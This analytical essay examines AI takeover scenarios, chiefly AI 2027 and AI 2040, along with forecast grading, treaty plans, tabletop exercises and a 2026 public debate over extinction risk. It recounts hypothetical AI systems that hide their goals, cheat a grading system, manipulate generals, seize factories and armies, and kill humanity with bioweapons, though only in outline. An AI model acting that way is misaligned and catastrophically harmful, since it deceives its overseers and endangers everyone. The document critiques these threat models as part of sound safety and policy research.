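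AI 2027 has much less support for its account of Agent-4's goals. Its authors say researchers don't agree on what goals such systems would have, and they call their own account "best-guess speculation". Some experimental evidence supports it, including an OpenAI model that cheated its grading system during training. But the account depends on a guess that by spring 2027 the leading models will reason in strings of numbers that people can't read. The authors write that if the models still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story should be more optimistic.

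In the part of the scenario after the committee's vote, the authors are guessing what systems smarter than people would do. They make the same chess comparison as Yudkowsky, but they still described a route because they thought a story that stopped at "the AI finds a way to win" would lose much of its value.

The AI Futures Project says in its *About Us* that April 2027 is the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. Six of the ten steps in the table come after it. The project's tabletop exercises start from that point in the story and end very differently. In some the AI follows human intentions, in others it doesn't, and a few end in a world war.

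### A long build-up and a short ending

AI 2027 describes in some detail how China steals Agent-2. Spies use an employee's access to about 25 servers, take roughly 4% of the model from each, keep the transfers slow enough to avoid a spike in network traffic, and finish in under two hours. The scenario covers the killing of humanity in only two sentences. Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

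RAND's researchers judged reaching the last survivors to be the hardest part of causing extinction, but *AI 2027* covers it in half a sentence. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) calls this step "far from the slam-dunk" that the story makes it. It suggests that if both sides had powerful AI, people might use theirs to detect a strange infection before anyone triggered it.

The authors could reply that by 2030 no powerful AI is on the human side. The American and Chinese systems have made their deal by then, and the AI Futures Project says everyone in the story knows humans would lose a fight. The AIs therefore take control first and kill people later, which is the Existential Risk Observatory's order. A reader who accepts the world of 2029 has little reason to reject what happens in 2030.

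The doubtful part comes earlier, when software gains control of factories and armies, which takes about two years in the story. Agent-5 persuades American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, the Chinese systems make the same argument in Beijing, and both governments let AI run special economic zones full of new factories. By the end of 2028 the factories produce a million robots a month.

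AI 2027 deliberately doesn't give Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 lobbies as people do, only better, and AI 2027 suggests the plot would still make sense if it were no better than a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems to overestimate lobbyists, since the plot needs two rival armies to take humans out of their decisions within months of each other. To support its account of the factories, AI 2027 cites the conversion of car plants in the Second World War, and the fact that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison by weight is weaker than it sounds, because a car factory relies on others for its parts, steel and chips. To copy itself, a robot economy would have to copy all of those suppliers too, or keep trading with the human ones, as it does in the story.

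Other takeover stories end just as briefly, but in different ways. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, most people die from a mould built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, and from ordinary warfare. The system needs about three months to develop the first key component and another month for the second. In Critch's story, people run out of food, water and air. A story about a system called Clippy ends with the remaining nuclear missiles launching all over the Earth, which would leave survivors, according to RAND.

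The scenario writers were probably more interested in how AI becomes superintelligent than in what happens afterwards, and they know more about the first subject. The *AI 2027* team has experience in forecasting, AI governance, software and chips, and its biographies mention no specialist in disease. The endings adequately illustrate what could happen after a takeover, and replacing one with another would change little in the story before it. But they would be poor evidence for anyone who doubts that AI could kill everybody, because the writers passed over the part that person wants to know about.

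### Grading the first year

Dates let anyone check a scenario as it unfolds. The AI Futures Project invited this, offering $100 for an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. In the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions. For each numerical prediction, they calculated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule.

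The scenario's predictions varied considerably in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. A leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Computing power grew mostly as expected. The top American companies were within two months of each other, whereas OpenBrain leads by three to nine months in the scenario.

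Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged within categories first, because seven of their 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

One of the lowest grades was for how much AI speeds up AI research. After the authors wrote the scenario, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The trial made the authors lower their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was only as high as their original estimate for early 2025. The AI Futures Project later said that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

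In July 2026 they revised the overall figure to "more like 75%", and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%. They use this figure to adjust the scenario's later dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, dividing those months by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and with that included they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. At 80%, the middle of the August range, the same division gives mid-2027 to late 2028, without allowing for the slowdown.

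During 2025 the forecasters moved their dates for the main milestones later. By February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, reports slightly earlier dates, and three different forecasting methods now give similar answers. They find this agreement somewhat encouraging, but methods designed by the same few people may share the same mistakes.

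### The timeline model and the year in the title

In June 2025 titotal, who also criticized the idea of diamondoid bacteria, published a long critique of the model behind the superhuman coder forecast. One of the main objections was to the assumption that AI systems' time horizon would double faster and faster. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The time horizon then becomes infinite in a little over three years, whether it is an hour today or a second. titotal saw little evidence for such a curve, and also objected that a graph the team had published didn't match the team's model.

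The team defends the curve by arguing that each increase in task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks requires learning to plan. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't establish the rate, which the forecast depends on heavily.

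In July 2025 the AI Futures Project revised the model, which moved its median date for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. In December it corrected the graph, which changed how closely real progress appeared to match the forecast. By early 2026, METR's measurements were at 104% of the pace of a corrected curve that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace of the faulty one.

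Many readers took the title for a firm prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. For example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance to the years before 2027, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 11% to 2029 and 9% to 2030, with the rest spread over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance reaches 50% only in 2030, and there is a 77% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of 2027.

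Alexander had tried to prevent the misunderstanding on the first day by subtitling *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The AI Futures Project published another clarification in January 2026. The authors are partly responsible for the confusion, since they put the year in the title and told the story without hedging, leaving the uncertainty to the notes.

### An earlier test

*AI 2027* had a predecessor, *What 2026 looks like*, which people can now judge almost in full. Kokotajlo published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote a history of 2023, and so on. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his scenario.

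In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo reviewed his earlier predictions with the journalist Clara Collier, who found them "frighteningly accurate". He had predicted training runs costing more than $100 million, American restrictions on selling chips to China, and models that write notes to themselves before answering. He expected companies to stop competing mainly on model size and to make models work longer on each answer, and he expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He also correctly predicted that safety researchers would tempt AI systems into treachery and then argue about what the results meant.

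He was wrong about propaganda. In the story, AI becomes so good at persuasion and censorship that by 2026 the internet has split into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but most were late. He thought AI agents would come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on problems in coding, mathematics and web research. The story also mentions Kamala Harris winning the 2024 election. She lost, but the technical predictions don't depend on the result, so he could have left it out.

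This is an impressive record for a story of its length, but it is only one story, and people remember it because it did well, as they remember Shell's. Kokotajlo challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had turned out more accurate. That would be a good way to compare storytellers, but a sceptic may think nobody can predict events in such detail, and that view could be right even if the sceptic wrote no story in 2021.

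### Whether the early steps support the later ones

Collier told Kokotajlo that she found parts of the second half of *AI 2027* implausible, but that his record made her nervous about dismissing them. She asked how much his record should change her mind. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", he answered. He pointed out that *AI 2027* extends fewer years ahead than the 2021 story did but covers more technological change, and agreed that each layer of speculation makes a story less probable.

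Suppose that in April 2025 a reader gave the software steps a 30% chance, and gave the rest of the story a 10% chance if the software steps happened. The whole story then had a 3% chance. If the software steps do happen, that chance rises to 10%, and the reader should be three times as worried. Further success with software can't raise the figure above 10% unless it changes the reader's mind about the later steps.

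Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions might show that he has good judgement, but his judgement about software may not carry over to politics and factories. He was best at predicting what AI developers would try next, and worst at predicting how governments and the public would use the results and how quickly companies could build chip factories. The second half of *AI 2027* depends mostly on politics and manufacturing, including what generals believe and how fast robots can build more robots. Kokotajlo rejects the idea that he generally expects too much too soon outside software. He notes that he predicted no effect on economic growth by 2026, and that he expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots when the real number is in the billions. Those are fair points about how fast people adopt AI, but people can start using a chatbot much faster than companies can build factories.

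Correct early predictions also support the scenario only over views that predicted something different. If one person expects coding agents to lead to a takeover and another expects the same agents to remain under human control, better coding agents support both views equally. The grades so far are therefore evidence mainly about Carlsmith's first premise, and hardly at all about the later ones that the superforecasters doubted.

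A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noticed a similar gap. Predictions about revenue and test scores can be graded, but nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. This is a problem for a scenario whose turning point is a model that hides its goals. Some evidence could still arrive in time. If leading models are still reasoning in readable English when they begin to automate research, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about a step that it describes as very important. If developers switch to unreadable reasoning and then find signs of sabotage, that will support the later steps more strongly than any revenue figure could.

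### Plausible parts and an improbable whole

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom the authors thank for feedback on their drafts, criticised the published story for needing too many things to go a particular way. He argued that multiplying the chances of all of them gives a tiny probability. In *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), the neurologist Steven Novella says he doesn't think the scenario is likely, but he finds its basic elements "all individually plausible".

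The authors accept that the exact story is very unlikely to come true and call it one of many possible futures. Multiplying the probabilities along a single chain of events, as Marcus does, leaves open the chance of an AI takeover by another route.

Removing one detail at a time shows what depends on it. Without the biological weapons, Consensus-1 would still control the robots and could find another method. Without the Chinese theft, the committee might have voted differently, because its main reason for continuing is that DeepCent is only two months behind. But the American companies have turned out to be closer together than in the story, so one of them could create the same pressure. The outcome depends more on the vote itself. The authors think humans could have stayed in control if the committee had stopped using Agent-4, and their second ending describes how.

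Novella also says the complaint he has seen most often from other experts is that the dates are too early. He suggests adding 20 years and asks whether that makes the reader feel much better. The delay wouldn't fix any flaw in the scenario's later steps, or remove the danger if they are sound. But, as he says, it would give people time to look for solutions, and 20 years is a long time in AI safety research.

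A vivid story about a race could also encourage one. *AI 2027* says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and racing ends badly in its plot. The White House ignores one Chinese approach about a treaty and rejects a second that comes with large concessions, and in the end neither country wins. But the plot works as a warning only for readers who believe in Agent-4's hidden goals. An official who finds those far-fetched may take seriously only the first half of the story, in which China steals an American model and a lead of a few months could decide a war. That official might reasonably conclude that the United States should guard its models better and build the next one faster.

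Nobody seems to have measured which lesson readers take away. A researcher could give some officials the whole story and others only the part before September 2027, then ask both groups about a treaty. The authors promised to say separately what governments should do, and in 2026 they published another scenario, *AI 2040*, built around a plan.

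## AI 2040 and tabletop exercises

*AI 2027* didn't say what governments should do. In October 2025, while working on a plan that would, the AI Futures Project described a test called scenario scrutiny, which it meant to apply to its own plan and wanted other people to apply to theirs. Supporters of a policy write a story in which it works. At each step, they ask what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a plan works only because some country overlooks an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why the country would overlook it.

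### What the test should expose

Some proposals turn out to have little substance. A person who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI may have no idea what that would look like in practice. Other proposals rest on a faulty comparison. Retraining may have helped workers displaced by earlier machines, but AGI could also do the new jobs that workers retrain for. Others set a goal but include no plan for what to do after reaching it. The writer Gwern asks people who want the United States to beat China to AGI what it would do in the year before China caught up. It could sabotage Chinese computers, sell China a licence or just enjoy the economic growth.

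A plan can also depend on a government keeping an agreement it would gain by breaking, or on a technology that doesn't exist yet. Or it can fail to address the main danger, which is the project's objection to relying on liability law.

Suppose Congress passes a law in 2026 that makes AI developers pay for any harm their systems cause, and events then follow *AI 2027* until OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The law may already have kept some risky products off the market, but Agent-4 isn't on the market and hasn't yet hurt anyone who could sue. To avoid the risk of losing control of Agent-4, OpenBrain would have to stop using it and give up its lead.

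The executives might still worry about a future lawsuit, but their company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose they see a 20% chance that Agent-4 will cause $10 trillion of damage, and the company is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $2 trillion, but the company's expected loss is only $200 billion. If switching off Agent-4 would cost more than that, the law gives them no financial reason to do it. There also might be no courts to hear a lawsuit after an AI takeover.

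A supporter of the law could improve it, for instance by requiring companies to insure powerful systems before using them internally, so that an insurer would have to examine Agent-4. Or the supporter could reject the story. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability looks better if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, because the courts could still make OpenBrain pay. It also accepts that some policies are meant to solve only part of the problem. In that case the supporter should find a story in which that part matters, then ask how likely the story is and how far they had to depart from their usual expectations to arrive at it.

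Passing the test isn't enough to recommend a policy. The project compares the test to asking a construction firm for a blueprint and a cost estimate, which a city can require from every bidder without hiring them all. The comparison is a little generous, because engineers can check a blueprint against the known properties of steel, but nobody has comparable data on what a Chinese president would do about superintelligence. A bad plan may therefore pass the test if a good storyteller writes the scenario.

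The project concedes that scenarios have four drawbacks. Readers may get stuck on details that don't matter, since it is hard to convey in a story that an event has a 38% chance or to show which events the plan depends on. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writers may become more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped. Writers may also grow too attached to one future and recommend something that works only there. The project calls this last drawback perhaps the biggest risk and proposes writing more scenarios to address it, which is close to the approach of the Centre for Future Generations. Tetlock's exercises suggest that overconfidence is also a serious problem. The project says that writing a scenario still leaves people less confused than arguing in the abstract, but it offers no evidence for this.

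### The plan

*AI 2040: Plan A* came out in July 2026. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project post announcing it, describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, government action delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the candidates argue over five options. The country could race ahead, slow down by a few months while keeping its lead, sabotage China's AI programme, make a deal with China to go slowly, or make a deal to stop altogether. The winner chooses the deal to go slowly, which is Plan A.

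The two governments don't trust each other, so each has to be able to catch the other cheating. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the governments can control where new ones go. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres, which are hard to hide. They expect to find 98.5% of existing chips this way. All these chips go into data centres that both sides can inspect.

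In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described two kinds of data centre. One is used to answer customers' questions, and its work stays private. Slow connections between its chips make it very inefficient for training new models. The other is used for research and training, and nearly all of its work is published so that outsiders can check for dangerous methods or hidden loyalties, and so that companies in other countries can catch up.

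Both countries raise the permitted level of AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the best human experts, and have huge numbers of these systems work on alignment under heavy guard. Around 2040, people become confident that the systems are aligned and give them the final say over a few things, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

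Alexander gives several reasons for not taking longer. Treaties tend to collapse, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let somebody train a dangerous system on equipment too small to find. And China might be using the missing 1.5% of its chips in secret. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times faster. By that rule, a secret effort with 1.5% of the chips would move seven or eight times more slowly than one with all of them. The project calculates that such an effort would take somewhat more than a decade.

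The same rule implies a danger in the plan, which Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls "dry tinder". If the world builds 100 times as much computing power during the deal and the deal then fails, research could go about ten times faster than before. A final step to superintelligence that would once have taken a year would then take about five weeks. To guard against this, AI 2040 proposes mutually assured compute destruction, which means placing the new data centres where the other side could destroy them if the deal broke down.

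This would remove most of the extra computing power, but not the better algorithms that everyone had published in the meantime. It also relies on two governments blowing up each other's most valuable property during a crisis, perhaps over Taiwan, without starting a larger war.

### How writing the story changed the plan

In an early version, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. The authors then noticed neither country would be able to check what the other was doing, because much of the technology for this didn't exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. This also changed what they thought people should work on now. Alexander says the technology could be ready in one or two years and that he has recommended grants to organisations building it.

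This is a good result for scenario scrutiny even if the story doesn't come true. Rivals who expect cheating will need a way to detect it under any agreement they sign, whether in 2029 or 2035.

AI 2040 has another problem that went unnoticed until after publication. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he possibly regretted a story in which almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it may be easier to pass and because a country already following similar rules would find an international agreement easier to negotiate.

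### "Selective Optimism"

Richard Ngo, a part-time consultant the project employed to criticise drafts, had raised a similar point. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises Ngo's critique, "Selective Optimism", along with dozens of other reactions. Ngo calls *AI 2040* an optimistic forecast, which is neither a prediction nor a list of recommendations. Readers can't tell whether the authors want an event in the story, don't mind it, or dislike it but consider it unavoidable.

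Ngo's main example is the handover of power to AI systems in 2040, only a year after people in the story begin to trust them. He would want the handover to go far more slowly, because most people couldn't understand the change in time to consent to it. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. According to thezvi, Larsen's team would also prefer a slower handover.

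That reply helps readers who open the supplement, but it does little to defend the title. The date in the title is partly a storytelling convenience. Alexander, speaking only for himself, writes that superintelligence follows so soon after the handover "just for narrative flow". He thinks that if the systems say they need until 2100 to be sure it's safe, people should give them that long.

Ngo advised removing every date after the deal. thezvi disagrees, predicting that critics would have mocked the omission. But unlike the dates in *AI 2027*, dates that depend on a treaty can't be checked unless governments sign it. An official would learn more from a condition, such as which safety results both countries need to see before they raise the limit, than from a date.

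Ngo also objects to treating a race with China as the starting point. He expects AI to cause so much trouble inside both the US and China that their leaders will become cautious, and he worries that talk of a race helps to create one. Larsen answers that people in Washington already think and talk in terms of a race, so a plan that ignored this would have no effect. Ngo and Larsen may both be right. Kokotajlo's second thoughts about domestic regulation bring him somewhat closer to Ngo's view.

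Their third disagreement is about speed. Rodriguez and Cox note that even with the slowdown, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year. The government pays every American a dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Ngo points out that AI's effects on the world have so far lagged well behind its test scores, and doubts that anyone wants change this fast. thezvi thinks the scenario is too optimistic about growth, but that slower growth wouldn't alter its recommendations much. Slower growth would weaken the political case, though, because Alexander's argument for the plan relies on a surplus large enough to satisfy everybody, including people who hate the idea of slowing down.

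### Whether governments would do it

Alexander openly states the scenario's main assumption, that America makes only good choices. Every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when it would benefit from doing so. The scenario therefore exempts the most important actor from the rule about incentives. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo defends this by saying it's still good to recommend what would be good "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

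That is a fair defence of the first decision, because anyone testing whether a policy would work has to imagine somebody adopting it. The defence is harder to extend to the next ten years. A deal signed in 2029 has to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036, and if each has an 80% chance of producing a president who keeps it, the chance that both do is 64%. The AI 2040 team has published its own estimates of how long a deal might last, and its wish to finish within about a decade shows that it takes the problem seriously.

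The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn said his first reaction was that too many unlikely things had to go right for the plan to work. He then decided that this showed the problem was hard, not that the plan was bad. Even if he is right, the number of unlikely things the plan depends on still matters to someone choosing between it and a less ambitious one.

By its own rules, AI 2040 has to make China's part believable. It argues that an enforced tie would suit China, which shares many American fears about AI and is behind. Some critics reply that China would never sign a deal that kept it behind, and that America would insist on staying ahead. Plan A seems to answer the first objection, since open research would help Chinese companies catch up. But that makes it harder to see why America would sign, and the story relies on a wise president to agree to the deal.

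A reader of the launch post noticed that nationalization was missing as an option. If voters fear AI companies and every candidate needs a bold policy, a candidate could propose taking the companies over. The government already has legal powers it might use, and the companies aren't popular. Scenario scrutiny should catch this sort of overlooked incentive, and a plan that relies on many competing companies needs to address it.

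Another reader objected to the idea of equilibrium, because leaders such as Donald Trump often act on ego or whim. The AI Futures Project replied that it uses equilibrium only as a sanity check. A plan may depend on a president behaving irrationally, as long as its author argues that he will probably behave in the way the plan requires.

### A critic writes the next chapter

The most useful objection was a scenario from a commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, who doubted that governments could slow the discovery of better algorithms.

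India's leading company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and a lenient Indian regulator approves it. Academics write to the American agency in charge, saying that the company's model seems smarter than it should be. The agency has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because an offshore data centre is harming fish. By the time it has talked to the Indians, European and American companies have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that the method may be making models more inclined to scheme. The agency takes another month to tell the president, who has a speech to give about the fish and is busy with a war.

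Everybody in this story follows their incentives, and nobody cheats on the treaty in any dramatic way. The commenter concluded that regulation of this kind might halve the speed of progress at best, and would reward whoever was most willing to bend the rules. The story shows that finding out about a dangerous method isn't enough, because someone still has to decide that it's dangerous and persuade a president to care. It doesn't show that the plan would fail, because, as the commenter admitted, AI assistants might make the agency much more competent.

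Plan A also relies on openness to slow AI development, since companies have less reason to look for new algorithms if they can't keep them secret. Another commenter reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author, had found compelling the objection that openness may attract researchers, because they like publishing. Dean agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators, which makes the Indian story more worrying.

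The first commenter preferred to destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips. Governments are better at controlling objects than ideas, and rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to repair a broken agreement. One author replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner a much greater advantage if nobody else had any. The commenter thought spies would probably discover the stock. They were now comparing two specific plans under the same threat, which they could not have done with the slogan "win the race".

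### Readers who reject the premise

Many people rejected the scenario before getting to its details. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found it so implausible that he struggled to know where to start, because he doesn't believe superintelligence would bring near-omnipotence. The technologist Ramez Naam thinks a runaway improvement in AI is improbable, and that controls on this scale are likely to lead to authoritarian government, whatever the intent. AI 2040 aims for the opposite, and Kokotajlo ranks the concentration of power second among the dangers he wants to avoid, after loss of control. But Naam's objection is reasonable for anyone who shares his forecast, since they would see the plan's drawbacks and none of its benefits.

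Nate Soares doubts the plan for the opposite reason. He calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but expects that humans and AI systems working together on alignment would settle on wrong answers. He hopes that attempting the plan would produce enough frightening evidence that governments would switch to a complete shutdown.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, isn't sure which side is right. He suggests that the two sides agree now on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or a catastrophic pandemic, and on what governments would do if enough of them occurred. Sceptics could accept because they expect the triggers never to happen, and worried people because they expect them to happen. thezvi likes the idea but asks who would honour the agreement, since people have crossed earlier red lines almost without noticing. The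 first clear trigger might also come too late to help. Still, the proposal would have each side say in advance what would count against its view, which a long scenario doesn't do by itself.

### Giving the roles to different people

In a tabletop exercise, players decide what each party in a scenario does, instead of the scenario's writer deciding for all of them. A facilitator describes the starting situation and gives each player or team a role, such as the White House, the Chinese leadership, an AI company or the AI systems. Players negotiate, often in private, and say what they will do over the next few months or years. The facilitator works out the consequences, sometimes by rolling dice, and describes the new situation, which starts the next round.

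The AI Futures Project says its exercises are useful partly because each participant pursues the goals of one role, which produces scenarios roughly in equilibrium. Somebody playing China has no reason to help an American plan succeed, and may spend the whole session looking for ways around it. Players can also take offence, which a calculation of national interests doesn't account for, so the exercises partly answer the objection about leaders who act on whims.

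The project's *AI 2027* sessions have ended in different ways, which is good evidence that the players' choices matter within the game. But the share of sessions that end in a takeover isn't an estimate of how likely a takeover is, because the players and rules aren't a random sample from possible futures.

The longest-running game of this kind is probably Intelligence Rising, in which players run governments and companies competing to develop advanced AI. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox described an early version in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), after more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. They wanted to explore possible futures and train people who might have to deal with them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years.

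The facilitators saw races destabilise the simulated world, and they thought cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players did reach international agreements, but often had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These observations bear on Plan A, which needs an agreement to last for a decade. But the facilitators had also helped design the game, and its rules may have shaped what they saw. For example, cybersecurity is bound to matter if the rules let one team steal another's model.

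RAND has used exercises to study the narrower problem of how American officials would respond once a crisis had begun. In one, called Robot Insurgency, participants played senior national security officials facing cyberattacks that turned out to involve AI systems outside human control. They needed to work out who or what was responsible, because the right response to a foreign government is very different from the right response to a program nobody is directing. An exercise like this can show that officials have no procedure for switching off a rogue system, but it isn't evidence that they will need one.

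### What players learn

Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe their game is good at exposing players to the complexity of AI governance. They may well be right, and players may agree, but that would not show that the game made players' beliefs more accurate. Playing through a vivid AI takeover could leave someone with a better understanding of racing, an inflated estimate of the danger, or both.

To separate these effects, researchers would need to ask players for their probabilities before the game, just after it and some months later, and ask the same of similar people who had spent the same hours reading a briefing. They could then use short-range questions about AI policy to test whether the players had become more accurate or only more worried.

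Role play has predicted outcomes well in at least one comparison outside AI. Kesten Green (2002) gave descriptions of six conflicts to game theorists, to people who relied on their own judgement, and to groups who acted out the roles. The role players' forecasts were right 64% of the time, against 37% for the game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement. This is encouraging for questions such as whether two governments would reach a deal. But the conflicts were between people, and a written description could convey their interests. In an AI exercise, somebody also has to decide how fast the systems improve and what goals they have.

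The facilitator or whoever wrote the rules usually decides how fast AI advances in the game. Players will find that governments react too slowly if the game allows one year between human-level AI and superintelligence, but may find that governments cope if it allows twenty. Neither result shows how long the real gap will be. The outcome also depends on who plays. AI safety researchers playing generals may be more or less willing to give up control of weapons than real generals would be. Players also know that the session will end and that nobody will vote them out of office, so they may take risks just to see what happens.

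Organisers can find out how much these choices matter by running the same opening several times and changing one choice at a time. They could give Plan A's treaty to diplomats and then to AI researchers, or use facilitators who disagree about how fast AI will improve. If the treaty fails in nearly every session because nobody can verify it, the authors need to fix verification. If it fails only under one facilitator, they should first check that facilitator's assumptions.

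## The public argument of September 2026 over how AI would kill everyone

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X, without describing a scenario, that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts drew tens of millions of views, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

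Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Both men feared the systems that would come after AI began improving its own successors faster than people could supervise. NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* reports that Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low, and Coxon told CNN that the worst those models could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure.

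In a news article, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) asked "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" and answered that people might turn AI into a weapon or lose control of it. A rogue system might then develop biological weapons, cripple infrastructure or centralise power. The article doesn't explain how any of these dangers would kill everyone. It also cites a survey in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%, and from false information at 12.8%. Catastrophic harm is a much broader category than extinction, which a reader could easily miss under that headline.

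Coxon admitted that he needed to get better at explaining how AI would cause extinction. He found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times. On *The Daily Show* on 5 October, he gave a forecast about AI's capabilities but still didn't explain how extinction would happen. According to RadarOnline's *This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined* (2026), he said people at Anthropic were asking whether the model they would train in a year's time could take over the world, and that their answer was "probably not".

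He was a good witness to what his colleagues believed and how fast the models were improving, but he had no special knowledge of viruses or armies, which many of the questions were about.

Some critics questioned the motives of people who give such warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, called the arguments "sci-fi" and said they help AI companies recruit. Donald Trump called the fears a hoax. Coxon denied that this was a marketing stunt, and he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes a publicity motive less likely. A warning can also be true even if it benefits a company, so the other objections matter more.

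### The missing physical steps

CNN asked Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, whether an AI system could make a plague. In the article, which Scripps News carried, he compared the task to building with Lego without instructions. Temperature, sequence and surroundings all matter, he said, and one misplaced piece can ruin the result. If building this way usually worked, designing drugs would be very easy. He added that anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons online, yet such weapons are rare because governments control the supplies and enforce the law.

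Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered that a system could trick a person into doing the work. Scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, and he found it easy to imagine a much smarter system deceiving one of them into building and releasing a virus. Soares suggested a fully automated laboratory. He also worried about robots that can build power stations, factories and more robots, because people would eventually be unable to turn the AI off. CNN noted that Elon Musk had repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling a humanoid robot, which is an easier goal than getting robots to build one another.

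Larsen explains how software could get somebody to act for it, but this barely addresses the Lego problem, because the deceived scientist would face the same difficulties as any other scientist. To overcome them, the system would also have to be far better at practical biology than people are. That may happen, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Soares's laboratory scenario depends on the same claim, and on somebody having built the laboratory and left it poorly guarded.

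Xing's two points are stronger together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt to make a weapon has a 5% chance of working. An attacker who can try 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, so a high failure rate is poor protection by itself. But if each failure also carries a 10% chance that somebody notices and stops the attacker, the chance of success falls to about 34%, even with unlimited attempts. If the chance of being noticed and stopped is 50%, it falls below 10%. The dispute therefore depends on detection as much as on biology.

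Defenders can fairly reply that all of Xing's evidence comes from human attackers. Chemical weapons are rare partly because few people want them, and governments that did want them have made them in large quantities. An AI that could hide its orders among thousands of legitimate ones might also be harder to notice than a terrorist. But neither point explains how a working virus would cause extinction. RAND's researchers thought the hardest part would be reaching the people the disease missed.

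### What an official could do with a scenario

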